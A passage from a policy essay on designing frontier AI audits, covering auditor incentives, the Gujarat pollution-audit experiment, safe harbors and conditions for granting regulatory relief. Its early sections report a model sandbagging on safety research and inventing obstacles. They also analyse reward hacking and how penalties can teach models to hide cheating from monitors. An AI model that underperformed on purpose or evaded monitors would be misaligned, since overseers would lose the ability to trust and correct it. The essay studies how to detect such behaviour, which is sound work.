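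The strongest evidence of candor is OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. OpenAI admitted that its monitors had mostly missed the behavior and that it had not found the exact cause. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the underperformance, and it is embarrassing for a company that relies on its models to help with safety research.

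This record suggests only that OpenAI can be very frank about a problem once it has decided to publish, but is less reliable about deciding to publish. A regulator could track this by keeping a list of incidents that outsiders discovered and checking how many the developer had already reported. If the developer had reported only four out of ten, its reports are probably also missing many incidents that outsiders didn't find. With so few developers and incidents, the estimate would be rough for several years.

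### When penalties favor concealment

Punishing detected misconduct may reduce it, or may favor misconduct that is harder to detect. Hochberg's paper raises this question about AI models in training, but it also applies to firms. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different behaviors, and training makes the rewarded ones more common. A developer that catches a model cheating can withhold the reward, but cheating that the developer misses is still rewarded, so training may favor it.

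Suppose completing a task earns a reward of 1. Cheating subtracts 0.05 for effort, and hiding the cheating subtracts another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. The table shows the average net reward for each choice when the model correctly predicts that it can't solve the task honestly.

| Choice | No penalty | No reward for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | No reward for detected cheating, and 0.90 for an honest report |
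|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Without a penalty, the model does best by cheating openly. Once the developer withholds the reward for detected cheating, the model does best by hiding its cheating. The monitor then flags 10% of the cheating instead of 90%, so cheating appears to the developer to have fallen sharply, although the model cheats as much as before. To make concealed cheating worse for the model than giving up, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it. A fine on top of the lost reward could also work, but if the monitor still caught only 10%, the fine would have to exceed eight times the reward.

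The penalty works better on tasks the model expects to solve. If the effort of honest work takes 0.10 off its reward, solving a task honestly yields 0.90, more than it can get by cheating. In this example, the model works honestly as long as it puts the chance that the task is impossible at about 11% or less.

The developer has two better options. It can repair the test so that cheating never earns a reward, which removes the reason to hide it. Or it can reward the model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, as long as that reward exceeds the 0.80 that concealed cheating earns. OpenAI now says it rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something, to avoid teaching models to evade the monitors.

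Rewarding reports could lead a model to call a hard task impossible to avoid the work. The developer therefore has to check some reports and withhold the reward for false ones. But checking too many can encourage secret cheating. If the developer checks 20% of reports, a model that puts the chance that a task is impossible between 11% and 44% still does best by cheating secretly, because an honest report might turn out to be mistaken. Checking 12.5% removes that range, but the model then reports every task it has real doubts about, including many it could have solved. The developer would struggle to find the right percentage in practice, because it depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

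The timing of the reward can matter too. When Hochberg simulated a single neural network that learned all the tasks together, the network often kept concealing its cheating instead of reporting honestly if the developer introduced the reward late. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

Experiments with real models partly support the theory. Baker and colleagues withheld a model's reward whenever a monitor caught it cheating. After long training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. Cundy and Gleave found that models trained against a less accurate lie detector deceived in over 85% of responses, while models trained against a more accurate one responded honestly. Penalties can therefore produce honesty if detection is accurate enough.

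Hochberg's own analysis of 266 published training runs does not show that penalties increase concealment. The runs trained models to write code that passed a visible test, with a penalty when a probe of their internal activity suggested deception. A model that does much worse on additional, hidden tests may have cheated on the visible one. The gap between visible and hidden test scores exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. The analysis does show that low probe scores are no substitute for testing whether the code works. Of 119 runs with a low probe score, 75 had a gap above 10 points. Of these 119 runs, 67 also had a low score on a version of the probe that training could not easily alter, and 33 of those 67 still had a gap above 10 points.

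### Comparing two monitors

A fall in the number of flags from a monitor cannot show whether a penalty removed cheating or hid it. Hochberg proposes adding a second, independent monitor that the developer never uses to train the model or to choose which version to release. If the second monitor is better than the first at detecting concealed cheating, the two will disagree when some remains.

Suppose that 5% of episodes contain concealed cheating, and that the training monitor catches 10% of these cases while the independent monitor catches 60%. In 10,000 episodes, 500 contain concealed cheating. The training monitor flags 50 of them, or 0.5% of all episodes, and the independent monitor flags 300, or 3%. Their flag rates differ by

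(0.60 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. If the penalty had really removed the cheating, the expected difference would be zero.

This calculation assumes that the monitors are equally good at catching open cheating and never flag honest work. An independent monitor that wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest episodes would produce almost the same difference with no cheating. The auditor also has to know how sensitive each monitor is. If the independent monitor catches only 35% of concealed cheating, a difference of 2.5 points means that 10% of episodes contain it, twice the earlier estimate. An auditor can measure how often each monitor misses cheating or flags honest work by planting known examples of both among the episodes.

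Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement. A model may have learned to evade both, particularly if they work in similar ways, or it may recognize when someone is checking. So the monitors should examine different kinds of evidence, as different as the interest rates German banks charged and the risks they reported. For example, one might read the model's reasoning while the other runs its code on new tests.

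### Where the comparison with firms holds

A firm that expects to be penalized only for what inspectors find faces much the same choice as the model in Hochberg's example. The closest equivalent of the model's impossible task is a rule that the firm doubts it can meet. Suppose a developer has promised to finish a set of safety tests before a launch date, and its engineers need another month. If the regulator punishes every missed test it discovers, the developer may rush the tests and describe them vaguely. Letting the developer report the problem and get a short extension gives it a reason to tell the truth. As with self-reported violations, the relief has to be worth more than the developer expects to gain by staying quiet.

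The regulator can also reduce the reward for cheating, which doesn't require catching anyone. If a developer earns lighter oversight by scoring well on a public test, it gains by gaming the score. It gains less if the relief depends on a fresh test that it hasn't seen.

But a firm differs from a model in training. A model may need many rounds of training before concealed cheating spreads, while a firm's managers can read a new rule and change their reports the next day. Managers can also go to prison or lose their careers, and some will be honest even when it costs them money. Hiding something in a company usually requires several people to keep quiet, and any of them can go to a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblower protections make concealment riskier, and Hochberg's model has no close equivalent to them.

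The two-monitor comparison carries over more easily. A regulator can compare the measure that earns relief with one the firm has had no reason to manipulate, such as incident reports from customers. But once the second measure starts to affect relief, firms have a reason to manipulate it too. The regulator can slow this down by using the second measure to decide where to investigate, and by changing it from time to time.

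### Surprise audits and secret tests

Secrecy can protect audits and tests from gaming, because a firm can't prepare for one it doesn't know about. Two simulations published in 2026 suggest that secrecy helps under certain conditions.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports on itself every six months for six years. It tests five simple forms of gaming against five audit policies. Random audit dates made no difference if the firm knew them in advance, and a firm that adapted to them was never caught. When the auditor kept the same kind of schedule secret, it detected the misreporting in all 30 simulated histories, usually within the first few reports.

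Some misleading reports went undetected even with more frequent audits, because they rested on too little evidence for the auditor to tell an error from chance. A rule requiring a minimum amount of evidence exposed these reports at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest firm with few cases. When a firm exaggerated steadily, auditing every report after a suspicious one halved the unaudited error compared with regular audits. This did not solve the problem of too little evidence, so an auditor would need both rules.

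The simulation leaves out much of what makes real audits difficult. The auditor always knows the true figure when it checks a report, and the firm has no profits, penalties or reputation to consider. Burnat and Davidson neither claim that real firms behave this way nor estimate how often they do. Their results are most useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed audit schedule before anyone adopts it.

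*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, which decide how to spend their budgets partly on the basis of test scores, and 51 groups of customers with different needs. It compares public tests with private ones, whose questions are secret, by measuring the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfied the customers whose needs most resembled the test. Keeping the questions secret narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 tests and widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

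The gap widened because the private versions weighted skills differently from the public ones. The clinical test, for instance, was mostly meant to measure medical knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for general reasoning. The simulated companies had invested heavily in reasoning, so their scores rose even though their models were no more useful to doctors. When the researchers kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, the gap no longer widened consistently.

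Dave and colleagues built these differences in weight into the simulation and do not know whether real private tests have them. They also chose the customers' needs themselves, and when they counted only customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 tests switched between narrowing and widening. They present the results as hypotheses to test on real rankings. Still, a regulator that uses secret questions can guard against this problem cheaply by publishing the skills a test should measure and how much each one counts, and by having independent experts confirm that the secret questions match what it published.

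## Designing frontier AI audits that can justify relief

A developer that passes an audit may ask its regulator for lighter oversight. How much it should get depends on what the auditor could have missed. For example, an auditor who spends three weeks testing one model cannot rule out that the company has a more dangerous one that it uses only internally. The regulator and the developer should therefore agree on the terms before the audit starts, including the claim being audited and the events that would end the relief.

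### Define the claim

An auditor can verify a specific claim, such as that a model completed none of 60 listed attacks on a simulated network while running with the same safeguards that customers get, but not a general claim that a company takes cybersecurity seriously. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' claims are often too vague to verify. They would have auditors judge a company against the law and industry practice as well as its own claims, so that it cannot pass by claiming almost nothing.

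An auditor can also assess one model correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A company may submit its best-controlled model while a version built for one large customer has weaker safeguards, or it may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as part of a larger system that carries out long tasks. And a company with a secure public service may leave the model itself easy to steal, so that a thief can run it without any safeguards.

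The claim under audit should specify the model version, its safeguards, the tools it can use and the uses the audit covers. The developer should also list its other models, including internal ones, so readers know what the auditor did not examine. Before testing begins, the developer and the auditor should write down which results would count against the claim.

### Fix the access

Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The last column of this table suggests a kind of relief for each level, based on their descriptions, though they do not make this match themselves. The costs are their rough estimates.

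| Level | Access and cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Relief it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months with versions of one model and some internal documents, for $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between the company's documents and its practice | Less duplicate paperwork about that model |
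| Moderate | Several months, with samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews, for $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, and broken internal rules in the areas examined | Secret training runs, long-running concealment and problems outside the sample | Fewer routine reviews and information requests, for a limited time |
| High | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything, for several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | The auditor's monitoring replaces most scheduled government reviews |
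| Very high | Continuous checks, including on hardware, and inspections at short notice, for several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion | Relief that requires proof of no hidden models, perhaps under a treaty |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier developers and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, but only if major investment began soon.

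A limited audit is a weak basis for valuable relief, because the auditor largely accepts what the company says and the prospect of relief gives the company a reason to slant it. Moderate assurance is a better minimum for reducing routine reviews, but the regulator must still assume that the auditor's samples were representative and that the company wasn't actively deceiving anyone.

Most outside evaluators now get only an ordinary user's access, and those who test a model before release often have a few weeks or less. The audit agreement should guarantee enough time and give auditors access to logs, staff and versions of the model without safeguards, which show what could happen if the safeguards failed. It should bar the developer from watching the tests or training models on the test questions. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against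 the claim being audited, as financial auditors do.

### Choose and pay the auditor

Good access helps little if the auditor has a reason to please the company. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India where a court has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution in three seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

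Auditors needed certification, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. These rules looked strict, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. Their study covered 473 plants, and they chose about half at random for these changes:

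- The research team assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

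At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles met the legal limit. Most of these readings (73% of the total) were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported higher pollution at the plants with the new arrangement, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from higher pay attracting more honest auditors.

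About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The regulator had also shown it was willing to act, cutting off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the study.

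Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if no one repeated the measurements, and without random assignment, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

Frontier developers mostly choose their own auditors. The companies in the September accord are to hire theirs by December 31, with no date for finishing the audits, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). These companies have even more influence over their auditors than the plants in Gujarat had, because an evaluator that displeases a developer can lose access to the developer's next model as well as a fee. The problem is worse when auditors also sell their clients other services. Enron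 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

An AI regulator could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement. It could charge every developer a fee, assign accredited auditors at random from those with no conflict of interest, and have a different team repeat part of the work. Bonuses should depend on how well the two teams' results agree, because paying auditors for each fault they find would encourage exaggeration.

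However, AI safety is harder to measure than smoke. Two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but the results of testing a model may depend on how skilled the team is at making it misbehave. The regulator should therefore base auditors' bonuses on work that another team can repeat exactly, such as running a fixed set of questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest studying whether insurers, industry levies or funds run by regulators could pay auditors, but they do not settle on a method.

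### Protect the auditor's independence

Changing who pays leaves other kinds of pressure in place. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the problem, as it was explained to him, was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

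Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a legitimate policy selectively. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may now be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

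A moderate audit depends partly on interviews, so it is less reliable when staff are frightened. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the government's behalf. In those surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

An audit agreement should state what employees may tell the auditor without asking permission, and provide a secure channel for more sensitive material. It should also require the company to notify the regulator if it disciplines anyone who dealt with the auditor. An independent reviewer could then examine the company's reasons, and the company could still punish genuine leaks.

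Government testers can come under pressure too. The Commerce Department's testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

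Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding, but the center has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if someone had.

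Central payment could make this problem worse, because auditors would have a reason to please whoever controls the fund. In Gujarat, researchers with no stake in the plants assigned the auditors. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee private auditors, with several sources of funding and board members appointed by more than one government. Auditors could also send each report to the regulator and a legislative committee on the same day, which would make it harder for either to hide a bad result.

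### Protect people who report flaws

Some flaws will be found only by people the developer did not hire. Developers' terms of service, and how developers enforce them, can deter these people, because a researcher who tests a safeguard may lose an account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls on developers to protect good-faith safety research from both.

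Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safe harbor that also covers auditors. To qualify, testers would have to follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer most of this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

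An attacker might pose as a researcher, and publishing a flaw too early could help criminals. The conditions address both dangers, although a developer may struggle to tell an attack from a test while it is happening. The benefit is considerable because outside researchers can test a model at any time and in ways that neither the developer nor the auditor planned.

Auditors also need protection from liability, because an honest report could reduce a developer's market value by far more than the auditor could pay in damages. Without protection, auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues would protect them, provided that injured people still have someone to sue.

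Their safe harbor does not protect the developer from liability for problems an audit uncovers. They are wary of liability shields for developers, and warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not have prevented.

A regulator could offer narrower relief by promising not to penalize the developer for a problem the auditor finds, as long as the developer did not conceal it and fixes it on time. Without that promise, developers would have reason to steer auditors away from their weakest systems. The promise should bind only the regulator, so that injured people could still sue.

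### Select what to check

Suppose a developer gets a bad result in a safety test just before a launch. Reporting it would delay the launch and cost $50 million. Hiding it would save that money, but if someone discovers it later, it would cost the developer $200 million in fines, lost relief and further delays. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average only if checks catch hidden results more than 25% of the time ($50 million divided by $200 million).

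If the auditor repeats a random 20% of the tests, and a repeat exposes a hidden result 80% of the time, the auditor will catch it 16% of the time. If there is also an independent 12% chance that an employee or outside researcher will expose it, the combined chance is 1 − (0.84 × 0.88), or about 26%, which is just enough to deter the firm from hiding it. If those people are afraid to speak and the chance that they expose it falls to 2%, the total drops to about 18%, and the firm is better off hiding the result. To compensate, the auditor would have to repeat more than 29% of the tests.

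The auditor should draw the sample from internal test logs and computing records, because the system card lists only the tests the developer chose to publish. The auditor should also pick some tests by judgment, especially where there are signs of gaming.

Repeated tests can also produce false alarms. If the auditor repeats eight tests, and each repeat has a 2% chance of wrongly contradicting an honest result, an honest developer has a 15% chance of being falsely accused at least once. A second team should confirm any contradiction before the regulator imposes a penalty. If the teams' errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a confirmed false accusation to about 0.3%. If the second team confirms 95% of real cases, the chance of discovering a hidden result stays just above 25%.

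The regulator must also decide whether to announce how often it checks. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for audits of whether companies remove people's personal data from trained models on request. Thorough removal makes a model less accurate, so companies are tempted to do too little. The auditor can detect this only through statistical tests, and more tests cost more. In the paper's model of this problem, an auditor gets better value by announcing in advance how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret, because the announcement works as a commitment. In experiments with real data, the company did better too.

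Their model deals with data deletion, but the point about commitment also applies to safety tests. An agency that decides in private how many tests to repeat has a reason to save money by repeating fewer once it believes developers are honest, and developers know this. If they expect it to repeat only 5% of tests, they may hide bad results even if it plans to repeat 20%. Announcing the rate removes that doubt if the agency later publishes how many tests it repeated. But the rate has to be high enough to deter hiding. In the example, if the agency announced a rate of 10%, developers would know that they gain by hiding a bad result.

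The regulator should still keep secret which tests it will repeat and when. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, random audit dates achieved nothing once the firm knew them. Gujarat's combination of a public rate and unannounced visits would suit AI audits well.

### Publish the result

Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit report state its scope, the level of assurance, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, and any recommendations. It should also say what the auditor left out and whether that was because time was short, the material was not relevant or the auditor was refused access. The company's board and, where appropriate, the regulator would get the full report. The public could get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

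The developer should be able to correct factual errors and add a reply, but it should not be able to veto the report, a power Anthropic had over METR's review. The regulator should also register each audit when it begins. Otherwise a developer could commission three audits and publish only the most favorable.

### Attach the relief

Relief should remove work that the audit has made unnecessary, but not the means of finding out that the audit was wrong or has gone out of date. The table applies this principle to a developer that has passed a moderate audit.

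| Duty | Change after the audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that repeat information in the audit | Drop them | The regulator already has the information |
| Routine reviews of safety procedures | Once a year instead of twice | The auditor has recently examined the procedures |
| Incident reports | None | An incident may reveal something the auditor missed |
| Access for auditors and government testers | None | Without it, nobody can check whether the developer still deserves the relief |
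| Re-testing after a major change | None | The auditor examined a different version |

The last three rows set a minimum level of oversight that no audit result can reduce, much as the output floor limits what a bank can gain from its own model.

Relief can also reduce the cost of reporting a bad result. Suppose the regulator promises audited developers a faster decision when they report one, so that the delay costs $30 million instead of $50 million. A developer is then better off reporting if the chance of discovery is above 15%, rather than 25%. It would report even in the example where frightened employees reduced that chance to 18%. The regulator should speed up the decision by assigning more staff to it, and the developer should still have to fix the problem before launch.

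The $200 million cost of discovery would be hard to reach under present law. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, so even if discovery were certain, the fine would not outweigh a saving of $50 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a violation would have to last 200 days for the fines to reach $200 million. Until fines rise, most of the deterrent would have to come from lost relief and delayed launches.

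### Set the triggers for losing it

An audit covers a company at one point in time, but AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues would make a certificate valid only while its stated assumptions hold, including those about the model version, the safeguards and how customers access the model. They suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring a model's settings automatically. A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, is therefore not enough to justify continuous relief.

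The regulator should treat change and concealment differently. If a developer releases a much stronger model or changes its safeguards, the relief should pause, with no implication of fault, until an auditor has tested the new version. If the developer refuses access or hides a test result or an incident, it should lose the relief for a fixed period, such as two years, and have to pass a new audit before regaining it.

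Reporting a bad result should not in itself end the relief. Suppose the relief is worth $40 million and a developer would lose it by reporting. Reporting would then cost the developer $90 million instead of $50 million. Offering relief on these terms would make the regulator's task much harder, because checks would have to catch hidden results more than 45% of the time.

There is no agreed definition of a major change in an AI model. The regulator could choose a few tests and require a new audit when a model's score on any of them rises by a set amount. The regulator should measure the rise from the last audited version. If it compared each update only with the one before, a developer could make a large change in many small steps without triggering a new audit.

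### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Developers may object that audits cost too much. A $1 million audit is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on AI, but staff time and delays could cost more than the auditor's fee. A startup might abandon a product it could not afford to have audited. The regulator could let small developers begin with a limited audit that earns less relief. If audits are voluntary, careful developers bear a cost that careless rivals avoid, which is a good argument for charging the whole industry.

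The objection about secrecy is more serious, because a leak could help a rival or a hostile government, and developers may share the same few auditors. Auditors can reduce the risk by working at the company's offices, using monitored devices and dividing sensitive material among several people. Companies use similar precautions when they examine each other's secrets before a merger. Researchers have also tested technology that keeps each side's secrets from the other during an evaluation, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use. A developer that still considers access too dangerous can refuse it and give up the relief.

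The shortage of evaluators is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized safety evaluators probably employed only a few hundred people full-time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also lists a stronger evaluation system among California's remaining needs. Suppose a moderate audit takes eight people six months. Auditing each of six companies once a year would require 24 full-time staff, which the field could manage. Fully auditing four releases a year at each company would require 96, not counting repeat tests.

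To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and combining specialist groups with large professional firms. But a sudden increase in demand would encourage auditors to be less thorough. If there are too few auditors to meet demand, the regulator should delay the relief instead of accepting shorter audits, since a developer without an audit remains under ordinary oversight.
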